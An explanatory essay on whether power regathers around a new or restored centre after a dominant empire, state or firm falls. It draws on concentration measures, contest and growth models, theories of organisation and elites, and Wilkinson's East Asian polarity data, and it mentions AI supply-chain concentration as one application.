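# Does power gather around new centres when an old one breaks down?

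## What does the claim say, and how could it be wrong?

Empires, rulers, dominant firms and network hubs tend to lose their position eventually. A common claim is that power soon gathers again, either around a new centre or around the old one as it recovers. Historians study this question in the collapse of the Roman and Han empires, political scientists in revolutions and the withdrawal of great powers, and economists in the break-up of monopolies. Theorists have offered reasons why power should gather in few hands. The sociologist Robert Michels, for example, argued in 1911 that every large organisation comes under the rule of a small group. The claim now also appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies hold very large shares of the chips and computing capacity, and where it matters a good deal whether the fall of a leader would spread power or pass it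 to a successor.

### The image of a vacuum

Many people know the claim as a metaphor. *Strategic Vacuums Resulting from U.S. Retreat*, a notice for a public discussion from the New Lines Institute, a think tank, opens with "Geopolitics – like nature – abhors a vacuum". *The false peril of great power retrenchment* (Graefrath, 2024) collects similar remarks from American officials, including President Biden's promise in July 2022 that the United States would not walk away from the Middle East and "leave a vacuum to be filled by China, Russia or Iran".

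People who make this claim assume that the space is empty once the leading power has gone. Kassab, in *Power Vacuums and Global Politics*, defines a power vacuum as an ungoverned territory without legitimate state authority, which outside states and criminal or terrorist networks may try to control. Few places are that empty. Graefrath (2023), in *Power Vacuums in Great Power Politics*, objects that officials and commentators confuse the departure of troops with the collapse of authority, which rests on superior force and some acceptance among the governed. Soviet troops had left Romania by the summer of 1958, but Moscow still controlled the country. Even where authority does collapse, local states usually resist a newcomer, and the difficulty of overcoming them may deter it. Great powers compete for some vacuums and leave others alone, and Graefrath set out to explain why.

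The physics does not support the claim much either, since air that rushes into a vacuum ends up evenly spread rather than gathered around a new centre. The vacuum metaphor is also loose enough to fit almost any result. The New Lines Institute warns that a hasty exit can bring civil wars, coups or genocide, and that Russia, China, Turkey and Iran will exploit an American retreat. A long civil war without a winner and a quick takeover by a rival would both seem to confirm the warning, although power stays dispersed in the first case and gathers in the second.

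### Power, its sources and its centre

In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff starts from Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce intended effects. He separates collective power, a group's capacity to reach its common goals, from distributive power, which concerns who has power over whom. Max Weber defined power in the distributive sense, as the chance that a person or group can carry out their will even against the resistance of others. Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's wording for AI policy in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

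Claims about centres concern distributive power, which is how power is divided among actors. A centre is a state, ruler, firm, group or hub that holds a dominant share of the power in a defined system. Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold the power in that system. Both depend on shares of power rather than the total amount, so an actor can come out of a collapse with a larger share of a much smaller total.

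A centre's share of power depends on which kind of power is meant. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of social power, which Domhoff summarises in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Ideological power belongs to organisations that deal in meaning, norms and ritual, of which the Catholic Church has been the most prominent in Western history. Economic power comes from organising the extraction, transformation, distribution and consumption of material goods. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the regulation of a territory by a state. Many theorists treat military power as part of state power, and Schroeder, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on Mann's work, calls separating the two contentious. Mann defends the separation on the grounds that most past states did not control all the armed forces on their territory, and that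 armies have often overthrown the governments that nominally commanded them.

In Mann's theory, no source of power is more basic than the others, and people can convert one into another, as when a rich class buys political influence or an army seizes a state. But conversion takes time and can fail, so after a collapse some of the four sources may concentrate while others disperse. After the western Roman Empire collapsed, many small, weak states struggled on in its former territory, while the Church, as Domhoff recounts, greatly increased its power. Political and military power dispersed, while ideological power gathered in a single organisation. Whether power regained a centre in early medieval Europe therefore depends on which source is meant.

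### Four outcomes

Restoration means that the old centre, or the same people, regain dominance. It can happen inside one state. French revolutionaries abolished the monarchy in 1792, and in 1814 Louis XVIII, a brother of the king they had executed, took the throne.

In a succession, a different actor becomes the dominant centre. According to an essay in Reason, the Sui and then the Tang rebuilt an imperial state after the Han Empire collapsed in China. The last Han emperor gave up his throne in 220 and the Sui finished reuniting the country in 589, so this succession among the states of China took more than three and a half centuries.

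Partition produces several smaller centres, each dominant in its own territory or market. When Britain gave up its Indian empire in 1947, India and Pakistan immediately replaced it.

Dispersal means that power stays spread out for the whole period examined, with no dominant centre at the level studied. Europe after Rome is the standard example. It broke up into small kingdoms, aristocratic domains, communes and city-states, and according to a book review from the Cato Institute, it never again had an imperial government, except partly and briefly under Charlemagne and Napoleon. So dispersal has lasted about fifteen centuries among the states of Europe.

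Restoration and succession are both forms of reconsolidation, a return to high concentration of power, whoever holds it. The difference between them may be enormous for people who lived under the old centre, but the claim that power gathers again is true in both cases. The label can also depend on when observation ends. In France, the outcome as of 1810 was a succession, with Napoleon as the new centre, but by 1815 it was a restoration.

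### Levels and layers

The level is the unit over which we measure concentration, such as among states or inside one state. Mann's theory has a version of this distinction. Schroeder explains that, for Mann, political power has an outward side, the relations between states, which alternate between hegemonic empires and civilisations of many states. Its inward side is a state's power over and through its own society.

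Power can disperse among states while concentrating inside each of them, as happened in Europe. Mann estimates that as late as 1505 the functions of a European state almost certainly took less than one percent of national wealth, and they were marginal to the lives of most subjects. Centuries of war between rival states followed. Domhoff writes that only states with large armies survived, and only rulers who won the loyalty of lords and merchants could afford such armies. By the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815, in Mann's account, the state had reached its greatest size relative to the rest of society. War did much to cause this concentration of power within states, but no single state had kept control of the continent in all that time.

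A defender of the claim can nearly always rescue it by switching to a smaller political unit. If no new empire arose, the defender can point to kings, and where kings were weak, to lords who dominated their own peasants. Someone dominates a small unit almost everywhere, so if the defender can choose whichever unit fits, the claim is no longer about what follows the fall of an empire.

Supply chains raise a similar difficulty, because power can disperse at one stage and stay concentrated at another. The main stages, or layers, of the AI supply chain are chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of global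 AI computing capacity. If Amazon lost half its capacity to a dozen small cloud companies, power would disperse in the cloud layer, but TSMC's share of manufacturing could stay the same. A change of leader among the companies that build AI models would also not show who dominates the chips they all depend on.

### Measuring a return

The Herfindahl index is a standard measure of market concentration. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which sets out when American authorities presume a merger to be illegal, defines the index as the sum of the squares of the market shares. One firm with 100% of the market gives 100², or 10,000, while many tiny firms give a figure near zero. The guideline treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

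In an invented market, the leader has a 70% share and three rivals have 10% each. A court splits the leader into seven equal firms. Some years later, mergers and uneven growth have left seven firms of different sizes.

| Stage | Shares (%) | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4,900 + 3 × 100 | 5,200 |
| Just after the split | ten firms with 10 each | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
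| Some years later | 40, 15, 15, 15, 5, 5, 5 | 1,600 + 3 × 225 + 3 × 25 | 2,350 |

Squaring gives large firms most of the weight. The original leader alone accounts for 4,900 of the initial 5,200 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure, which rises from about 1.9 to 10 and then falls to 4.3. The split removed 4,200 points and the later changes restored 1,350 of them, roughly a third, so the market partially reconsolidated. A lawyer who applies the 1,800 threshold would call the market highly concentrated again, and a historian who compares it with the market under the old monopolist would call it much more open. Both are right, so researchers have to set the threshold for a "return" before they look at the data.

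The index also leaves out facts that matter for the four outcomes. It does not show whether the firm with 40% is a fragment of the old leader that has bought up the other fragments, which would move the market towards restoration, or an outsider, which would move it towards succession. A high index does not prove that a centre exists, since five equal firms produce an index of 2,000 and none of them dominates. A national index can also miss partition. Seven regional monopolies of equal size give a national index of about 1,430, below the threshold, although every customer faces a single seller and the index inside each region is 10,000. The Department of Justice therefore defines the boundaries of a relevant market before computing shares within it.

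Outside markets, the shares themselves are uncertain, because power over a country has no unit that can be counted like a firm's sales. Domhoff lists four indicators that researchers use instead: who benefits from the distribution of valued things, who holds the powerful posts, who wins disputes, and who has a reputation for power. He argues that each can mislead, as when the holder of a post has only formal authority, and that a finding is most convincing when several indicators agree. Researchers in international politics often use polarity, the number of great powers in a state system. The merger guideline similarly allows a count of significant competitors where market shares are hard to measure.

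### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a new dominant centre nearly always forms after an old one falls. The weak version is that one forms more often than we would expect from chance or from the usual state of the system.

Suppose a researcher lists forty falls, looks at each system fifty years later and finds a dominant centre in 24 of them, or 60%. The strong claim fails. Testing the weak claim also requires knowing how often comparable systems have a dominant centre anyway, which people who cite examples almost never supply. If that rate is 40%, something about the aftermath of a fall favours new centres. If it is 65%, the falls made no visible difference, or slightly delayed the return of a dominant centre.

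That comparison is hard to choose. Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* describes one imperial state after another as the well-established default pattern in many parts of the world, and post-Roman Europe as a dramatic break from it. Where empire is the default, one would expect a new empire after a collapse even without a theory about collapses. Concentration is also unusually low just after a system loses its centre, and a quantity that starts unusually low tends to move back towards its average. A fairer test would compare a newly broken-up industry with equally fragmented industries that had never had a dominant firm.

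This counting requires a fixed system, level and period. In the Roman case, the answer depends on which region counts as the system. Turchin (2020), in *Review of Escape from Rome*, points out that Byzantium and later the Ottoman Empire each unified most of the Mediterranean. Rome's fall therefore led to dispersal if the system is Europe, but if it is the Mediterranean basin, large parts came together again, first under the surviving eastern half of the old empire and later under a new power. The length of the period matters just as much. China had no lasting reunion within one century of the Han collapse, but it had one within four. With no time limit, the strong claim can never fail, because its defenders can always ask for more time.

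The cases that come to mind favour the claim, because collapses that produced no new centre are less memorable. People remember the French Revolution partly because of Napoleon. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes re-examined three well-known studies in comparative politics whose cases had been chosen by their outcome. When she tested their arguments on cases selected without regard to outcome, she reached a different conclusion each time. A list made up only of fallen centres that gained successors has the same flaw, and it can't show how often a successor emerges. Scholars also disagree about what makes a list fair. David Collier and James Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that arguments about selection bias often depend on how scholars understand the outcome and which frame of comparison they think appropriate.

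Including every country does not fully solve the problem. Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that data on all existing countries can still mislead if the factor under study affected which countries survived, as collapse plainly does. States that broke up and later reunited are still in the data under their own names, but those that broke up for good may be missing, or may appear as several new countries with short histories and no recorded collapse.

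There are also few independent cases. Domhoff reports that Mann objects to much comparative history because large civilisations have been in contact for several thousand years, which leaves too few separate systems for meaningful comparison. Forty falls in neighbouring states that fought, copied and conquered one another provide less evidence than forty unrelated ones would, and a difference between 60% and 50% among them could easily be due to chance.

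## Why might dispersed power gather again?

There are too few independent cases to settle the claim by counting collapses alone. A mechanism that explains why power would gather, and also implies when it would not, would help. Economists and sociologists have proposed several. Most explain why roughly equal shares of power tend not to last in general, and they apply to collapses mainly because a collapse can leave several actors with such shares.

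### Contests and decisiveness

After a centre falls, the remaining groups may fight over what it held. Whether a small lead then grows depends on the kind of contest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, analysed a formula that Gordon Tullock had introduced for contests between lobbyists:

p = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

F₁ and F₂ are the forces that the two sides commit, and p is either the first side's chance of winning everything or its share of a prize that both sides divide. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly an advantage in resources turns into an advantage in the outcome. If the first side commits a force of 60 and the second 40, p is 0.55 at m = 0.5, 0.60 at m = 1 and 0.77 at m = 3. As m rises without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, as the standard Lanchester equations of military combat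 assume.

Decisiveness also affects how much a side gains by fighting harder. When m is 1 or less, each extra unit of force adds less to a side's chance of winning than the one before. When m is above 1, each extra unit at first adds more than the one before. At m = 3, these increasing returns last until a side has about 79% of its opponent's force and a one-in-three chance of winning, so a side that is well behind has a strong reason either to catch up or to give up.

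Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when rivals of this kind can coexist without a ruler. He defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, and his examples included Chicago's gangs under Prohibition and fighting elephant seals. Each contestant divides its effort between producing and fighting. Anarchy lasts only if fighting is indecisive enough that extra effort put into it brings strongly diminishing returns, and if every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to remain viable. If either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or dissolve into a formless condition Hirshleifer called "amorphy", so the end of a balance among rivals need not produce a centre.

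Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor, but the members of a real militia would each prefer that someone else did the fighting. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, added this collective action problem to the model and found the opposite result: rivals can coexist even when decisiveness is above one and income requirements are strict. In both models, though, more decisive contests favour fewer contestants. In Hausken's, higher decisiveness makes the balance easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can survive together, while that number rises when fighting takes more resources.

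Neither result shows how quickly a lead would grow. As an illustration, suppose that the stronger side starts with 60% of the forces, and that each side's share of the prize becomes its share of the forces in the next round. This differs from Hirshleifer's model, in which contestants choose how much to fight.

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
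| 2 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Each round raises the ratio between the two shares to the power m. At m = 2, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25, then about 5, then about 26. At m = 0.5, it shrinks towards 1, which means equal shares. The same initial lead therefore grows into near-total dominance if m is above 1 and disappears if m is below 1.

With more contestants, concentration can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose ten groups succeed a fallen centre, one with 11% of the total force and the others with just under 10% each. If m = 2, the leader's share over the next six rounds is 12%, 15%, 21%, 38%, 77% and 99%. Someone who stopped observing after the third round would probably report that power had dispersed.

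The formula is the same whichever side is stronger. If the fallen centre keeps the largest remaining force, decisive contests should lead to restoration. If another group has the largest force, they should lead to succession. Contests that are not very decisive should lead to dispersal. The illustration assumes that winners can put everything they win into the next fight, which is often false. A conquered province may need a garrison, and its people may refuse to serve the army that defeated them.

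Losers may also keep something. Under Tullock's formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything at all. Hirshleifer's 1989 article offers an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two forces rather than their ratio. He expected it to fit contests with refuges, poor information, and victors who tire or become distracted. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units of force and the second none, yet the second still gets 6.7% of the prize. Taking that last share would take more force than it is worth, so remnants of a defeated group can survive for a long time alongside a dominant one.

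*The Economics of Power Consolidation*, a working paper (Papazyan 2025), uses this difference formula in a model where advantages carry over from one generation to the next. Many family lines compete for a fixed quantity of resources. Each generation inherits a stock of power, part of which wears away, and decides how much to invest in building it back up. More power means a better chance of winning the resources. Economists had already studied the case with two sides, a state and its society. When the two are closely matched, each keeps investing because the other does, and neither gets ahead. Papazyan calls this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. When one side is far ahead, both have less reason to invest, which he calls the discouragement effect, and dictatorship follows.

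His main result is that equality always becomes unstable once a society is large enough, while strong dictatorships and sufficiently narrow oligarchies remain stable. In his formula, the benefit of a little more power is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the contestant's current chance of winning. That product is 0.25 for each of two equal contestants, 0.09 for each of ten, and about 0.01 for each of a hundred, so in a large and equal society hardly anyone gains enough to make maintaining their power worthwhile. Someone who pulls ahead has more reason to maintain it. If one of ten contestants reaches a 20% chance and the other nine share the rest equally, the product is 0.16 for the leader and about 0.08 for each of the others.

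Papazyan concludes that current trends towards oligarchy "will not self-correct". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a model in which every line competes separately, so the weak cannot join forces against the leader. He acknowledges that the results change if the contestants are patient enough, and cites a bargaining model by Jeon and Hwang (2022) in which dictatorships are unstable when people look far enough ahead.

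### Growth and luck

Unequal sizes can also emerge without fighting, through random proportional growth alone. In this process, every firm, city or army has the same chances of growing or shrinking by a given percentage, whatever its size.

Dispersed power can gather again by chance, even when no firm is better than any other. In a simple example, sixteen firms start at size 100, and each year chance either doubles or halves each firm's size. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each of the sixteen possible sequences of good and bad years over four years happens to exactly one firm. At the end, one firm has a size of 1,600, four have 400, six are back at 100, four have 25 and one has about 6. The largest firm holds 41% of the market, and the Herfindahl index of market concentration has risen from 625 to about 2,140, which American authorities would call highly concentrated.

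Real firms do not double or halve every year, so the process would be slower. The leader's position is also insecure. In the fifth year it has an even chance of shrinking to 800, and firms that had 400 could draw level by doubling. Random growth therefore predicts concentration with a changing leader, which is succession, possibly repeated. The old centre is no more likely than others to return to the lead unless it is still larger than the rest after its fall. Power does not concentrate this way where large actors grow more slowly than small ones, or where newcomers enter fast enough to replace those that shrink.

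Increasing returns make a lead last longer because growth then depends on size. A telephone network with a million subscribers is more useful to the next customer than one with a thousand, so that customer joins the larger network and makes it more useful still. Economists call this benefit from other people's participation a network externality. An early lead, which may be luck, can settle the outcome, and a better rival that arrives later may fail because no one wants to switch alone. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cites W. Brian Arthur's 1989 work for the point that changing this kind of activity requires a great deal of coordination, which rarely happens. The QWERTY keyboard is the familiar example.

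Increasing returns explain why a network stays dominant better than why it would regain dominance. They protect a dominant network while it has most of the users, but once it loses them, they favour whichever network is now largest. The usual prediction is therefore succession by a new network, with restoration only if the old one keeps its lead in users through its crisis. Partition can result where the benefits are local, as with a language or a regional marketplace, because several networks can each dominate their own area. Concentration weakens if people can use several networks at once, if the networks connect to one another, or if additional users stop adding much value. Acemoglu also has a reservation about applying the idea to politics, because it accounts for the survival of particular arrangements but does not explain why a country's broad economic institutions persist while specific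 political ones change.

### Organisation

Robert Michels argued that power gathers again because of how organisations work. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes his summary of this iron law of oligarchy, "Who says organization says oligarchy". He also held that "Democracy is inconceivable without organization", in a passage reprinted in *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970). A class that wants to press its claims has to organise, but an organisation of any size cannot decide everything in a general meeting, so it appoints officials and delegates. They acquire experience, contacts and control over information that ordinary members lack, which makes them hard to replace, and they eventually dominate the people who elected them.

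If Michels was right, movements that overthrow a centre are especially likely to create a new one. Overthrowing a ruler takes organisation, so the victors already have a small leadership when they take office. His law predicts succession inside the movement or the state it takes over. Restoration is also possible if the new organisation needs administrators and only the old officials have the skills.

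The best-known reply is *Union Democracy* (1956), in which Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union. AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, an online summary of the book, reports that the union had two active political parties and free elections, and that its leaders often lost office. Printers' unusual circumstances helped. Their strong local unions and busy social life with one another let members meet and organise without going through the leadership, and a defeated official could return to a respectable and fairly well-paid trade.

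One union is enough to refute a law that admits no exceptions, but not a tendency, and the authors chose this union because it was exceptional. Their explanation is more useful than the single counterexample because it suggests that the tendency should fail where members have independent ways to organise and where losing office would do leaders little harm. Papazyan describes another exception, a model by Prato and Invernizzi (2024) in which a party's factions compete with one another but also work to beat a rival party. Under some conditions the party does better by sharing power internally, because factions with nothing to gain would not work hard.

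Scholars still dispute Michels's claim that large organisations become oligarchies. Papazyan quotes the sociologist Darcy Leach, who found in 2005 that almost a century of debate had produced no consensus on whether, or under what conditions, the claim holds. Papazyan also reports that Turchin and colleagues (2022) tested the influence of size and several related explanations, and identified military and agricultural technology as key causes.

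Even if Michels's iron law of oligarchy is true, it applies only inside each organisation. If an empire breaks up into thirty republics and a small group takes over each of them, the law holds in every republic, but power is still dispersed among the states.

### Protection from theft

People who live without a ruler may prefer a bad ruler to none. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares two kinds of bandit. Roving bandits take everything they find, because the next bandit would take anything they left, so people have little reason to plant or build. A stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people produce as tax. Both he and his subjects can be better off under this arrangement.

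Olson argues that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the territory. Suppose a theft yields 10 today but destroys 100 worth of future harvests. A bandit who will never come back takes the 10, but a ruler who collects 30% of the harvest would lose 30 in taxes, so he doesn't steal. He may also pay for roads or irrigation if his share of the extra output exceeds the cost.

Olson's argument depends on how long the ruler expects to last. He noted that a ruler who expects a short tenure gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to stay for twenty years would collect 160 and does better to leave it alone. One who expects to fall in five years would collect only 40 and does better to seize it. Few rulers feel secure just after a collapse, so Olson's condition is hardest to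 meet when his theory would have to explain how a new centre forms.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects instead that much of the argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising owner, which Stalin and Mao were not, though both were stationary. A ruler with other aims may ruin the territory that provides his income. This weakens the claim that subjects benefit, but it has less effect on the prediction that a ruler will emerge, because people cannot know in advance which kind they will get.

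Olson's theory doesn't explain which bandit will become the ruler. Farmers may all want a single protector without agreeing on which one, and the winner is the bandit who can beat the others. The demand for protection explains why resistance to a victor may fade, but explaining who wins requires something like Hirshleifer's contests. The theory also doesn't determine how much territory the victor will rule. Ten stationary bandits in ten valleys would all fit Olson's description. His mechanism predicts that theft will give way to rule within each valley, but it is as compatible with lasting partition as with a single ruler over all ten.

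### Informal power

A revolution or a new constitution changes the rules, but the old elite may keep its wealth, connections and weapons. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish de jure power, which people hold through political institutions, from de facto power, which they hold through means such as money or force. In their model, an elite that loses de jure power has a reason to invest more in de facto power, and this investment can partly or even completely offset the loss.

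Acemoglu (2019), in *Political Economy Lecture 9*, describes a model with many citizens and a few landowners, who own equal shares of the land. Each citizen is too small to affect the result and so has little reason to spend anything on politics, but a landowner who helps to keep wages low gains across a whole estate. When democracy gives the citizens a formal advantage, the landowners have more to lose and more reason to pay for lobbying, bribery or armed men. The model can then produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic policy favours the elite.

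The American South is one historical example of power dispersing and then gathering again. After the Civil War, formerly enslaved men gained the vote, but most planters kept their land. White elites and their allies used violence, and later poll taxes and literacy tests, to remove most Black voters from the electorate again.

This is the only mechanism that specifically favours restoration, and it applies within a state because it concerns relations between an elite and its fellow citizens. It also makes it hard to tell whether an elite has regained power or never really lost it. If landowners lose office one year and control policy again the next, one historian may record a quick return to power and another may say that power did not change hands.

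Acemoglu and Robinson also derived conditions under which change lasts. In an earlier version of their paper, they added limits on what the elite can do with de facto power under democracy, which keep political institutions from becoming irrelevant. Society then moves between regimes partly by chance, but its current regime affects which one it is likely to have next. The model's logic also suggests that land reform would help change last by taking away the money that pays for influence. A larger elite would help too, because each member would be tempted to leave the expense to others, making it harder for the group to organise.

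### Forces that keep power apart

Weaker actors can combine against the strongest. Suppose three states hold 45, 30 and 25 units of force. The two weaker states have 55 units between them, and in a contest with m = 3 they would beat the leader about 65% of the time. The weakest could instead join the leader, destroy the middle state and take half of its force. It would then face its former partner with 40 units against 60, and would have only a 23% chance of surviving the next contest. A state that thinks one step ahead therefore has reason to protect its neighbour. If the leader already has 60 units, an alliance of all the others comes too late, because they have only 40 between them.

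In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook used a formal model in which states all want as much as possible of a resource that also enables them to defeat one another. They asked when alliances and promises of mutual defence would keep every state sovereign. No authority enforces these agreements, so an ally can stay at home while others fight, or accept a better offer from the leading state. Where alliances hold, power should stay dispersed among states, although each member may become more centralised in order to fight.

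Distance weakens an attacking army. If an army of 60 loses half its strength to supply problems and garrisons, it arrives with 30, and its chance of beating a home army of 40 falls from 77% to 30% at m = 3. The home army would suffer the same losses if it marched the other way. When every group is strongest near its own base, they will probably divide the territory, with borders roughly where their armies are equally strong. Mountains and seas have a similar effect, and cheaper transport reduces it. Distance matters much less where a seller can reach every customer at almost the same cost.

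People's ability to leave can also keep power dispersed. AcaWiki's summary of Olson's article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* says he argued that hunter-gatherer bands were small enough to decide by consensus, and that a band that grew too large or quarrelled could split. Conquering another band was not worthwhile, because its people produced too little to make up for the effort of controlling them. A would-be ruler in those conditions has few subjects to tax and no easy way to keep them, so power stays dispersed. People lose this protection when they depend on something they cannot take with them, such as irrigated fields, or when other groups already occupy the land they might move to. Similarly, a firm's customers and employees limit its power as long as they have somewhere else to go.

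Enforceable limits on power work partly by reducing how much power affects who wins a conflict. Papazyan's model includes a number that measures this effect, which he interprets as reflecting legal constraints and social norms as well as chance. When the number is zero, every contestant has the same chance of winning, and when it is very high, only the strongest can win. An independent court or a cap on campaign spending lowers the number, because wealth then gives a litigant or candidate less of an advantage. Such limits may also sustain themselves. Papazyan cites work by Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) in which a sufficiently successful democracy strengthens democratic norms among its citizens, and those norms in turn support the democracy.

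But someone has to enforce a limit, and the enforcer must be strong enough to constrain the strongest contestant. A competition authority can keep an industry dispersed because the state has more power than any firm in it. Keeping power dispersed among firms may therefore depend on concentrating it in the state, and power may gather again if the largest firm gains influence over the authority. States have no comparable authority above them, so limits on the strongest state depend on what the others are willing to do together.

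## What followed when one state lost its dominance over others?

Political scientists have made two rival predictions about what follows when a leading state loses its position. Kenneth Waltz wrote that "hegemony leads to balance" and believed that this had held throughout recorded history. In his theory, states that fear domination arm themselves and form alliances until no state stands clearly above the rest. Robert Gilpin argued in 1981 that leadership by one state is closer to the usual condition. States grow at different rates, so a challenger eventually catches up with the leader, and a major war often decides which state leads next. George Modelski described a similar sequence since about 1500, in which world leadership passed from Portugal to the Netherlands, then to Britain for two successive periods, and then to the United States.

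Waltz therefore expects power to disperse among states, while Gilpin and Modelski mostly expect a new dominant state to replace the old one. The same case can support both predictions. For example, a leading state might fall, two rivals might balance each other for fifty years, and one of them might then become dominant. A fair test has to measure how long such balances last and how much of history they cover.

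Modern Europe is a poor test of balance-of-power theory because theorists derived the theory from European history. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, therefore collected eight studies of older and non-European systems, including the Assyrian Near East, ancient India and early modern East Asia. They concluded that this evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about balancing. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about a review of four books, reports a similar verdict on the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version may be defensible, but only if it separates what Waltz said about the pressures on states from the results he predicted, because states can try hard to balance a leader and still fail to produce a balance.

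### Wilkinson's categories

The political scientist David Wilkinson classified world systems at fixed dates so that he could count outcomes as well as describe them. He defines a world system as a network of cities and states that fight, ally and negotiate with one another. The network must not be part of a larger one of the same kind. For each system, he wrote a narrative of conquests, revolts and tribute from standard histories, then assigned the system to one of seven categories at each date.

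In *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, Wilkinson (1999) applied this method at 25-year intervals to a system that at its largest covered China, Korea, Mongolia, Tibet, mainland Southeast Asia and early Japan. The right-hand column shows how many of his 116 codings fall into each category.

| Category | Meaning | Codings in East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpolarity | Many small states and no great power | 2 |
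| Multipolarity | More than three great powers | 32 |
| Tripolarity | Three great powers | 11 |
| Bipolarity | Two great powers | 14 |
| Unipolarity | One great power, whose lead the other states do not follow | 34 |
| Hegemony | One great power over subject states that run their own internal affairs | 11 |
| Empire | One state governs nearly the whole system | 12 |

The last three categories each have a single state at the centre and differ mainly in how the weaker states behave. In *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, Wilkinson explains that a state is a hegemon only if other states, especially former great powers, pay tribute, submit or follow its lead. Its own claim to supremacy is not enough. Each code describes only one year, so a system that Wilkinson codes as unipolar in 1500 and 1475 BC may have been different in 1490.

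### Thirteen falls in East Asia

One state dominated East Asia in 57 of the 116 codings, or 49%, so neither Waltz's balance nor Gilpin's hierarchy was the normal condition. Wilkinson concluded that the series does not support any theory that treats multipolarity, hegemony or empire as the norm. He described a number of long epochs, each with its own pattern.

Dominance by one state ended 13 times in the series and returned each time, though not necessarily under the same state. The next table groups the 13 cases by the structure recorded at the first coding afterwards. The years are counted from the last coding with a dominant state to the next coding with one, so the real gaps may be up to 50 years shorter.

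| Structure just after the fall | Falls | Years until one state dominated again |
|---|---|---|
| Two great powers | 7 | 50 (five times), 75, 100 |
| Three great powers | 1 | 100 |
| More than three great powers | 3 | 50 (twice), 275 |
| No great power | 2 | 400, 500 |

Dominance returned within a century in ten of the thirteen cases. It also returned in the other three, but after gaps so long that they contain 44 of the 59 codings without a dominant state. Those three cases would count as dispersal under a one-century limit, but they count as reconsolidation when there is no time limit.

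The number of great powers left after the fall made a large difference to how soon one state became dominant again. Whenever two remained, it took no more than a hundred years. Both times the system broke up so far that none remained, it took at least four centuries.

The earlier of these two break-ups followed the decline of the Zhou, who had dominated the Yellow River basin since about 1025 BC. They governed through subject states that had a good deal of autonomy. When a Zhou king tried to create a centralised empire, the leaders of those states removed him in 841 BC. The dynasty never recovered its hold on its northern frontier or its southern vassals, and in 771 BC an alliance of frontier peoples captured the capital and killed the king. By 722 BC there were about 170 states in the former Zhou lands, and the ten most important were roughly equal in power. No state dominated the whole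 system until Qin did in the third century BC. Qin did eventually succeed the Zhou as the dominant state, but this took five hundred years, and ten generations in between could have believed that power had dispersed for good.

Waltz and Gilpin wrote mainly about systems that contain great powers, and neither prediction covers a collapse of this kind. Kopalyan (2014) complained in *After Polarity* that the field had no developed account of nonpolarity and few systematic studies of what unipolar systems turn into, and set out to provide both. In the East Asian series, nonpolarity followed only two of the thirteen falls from dominance, but those two led to 34 of the 59 codings without a dominant state.

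### Restored, replaced, or never quite fallen

Wilkinson's narrative shows whether the same state was dominant before and after a gap between "unipolar" periods, which the coding alone does not. In the later centuries, it was sometimes the same state and sometimes a different one.

In 1449 the Oirats, a Mongol people, heavily defeated Ming China and captured the emperor. Wilkinson codes the system in 1450 as bipolar. But the Oirats could not take fortified cities, and their leader Esen, facing factions at home, made peace with the Ming and was soon assassinated. By 1475 the Ming were the only great power again. Burma followed a similar course a century later. A warrior king united the country, conquered Siam twice, and made Burma the equal of Ming China by 1575. But the wars exhausted Burma's people, Siam rebelled and repelled repeated invasions, and by 1599 Burma had broken into warring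 pieces.

Both cases count as restorations within fifty years, but the Ming state did not collapse in either. In each, a challenger rose to match it and then fell apart. The quick returns in the table are weaker evidence about collapses than they first appear, because some came from a challenger's failure.

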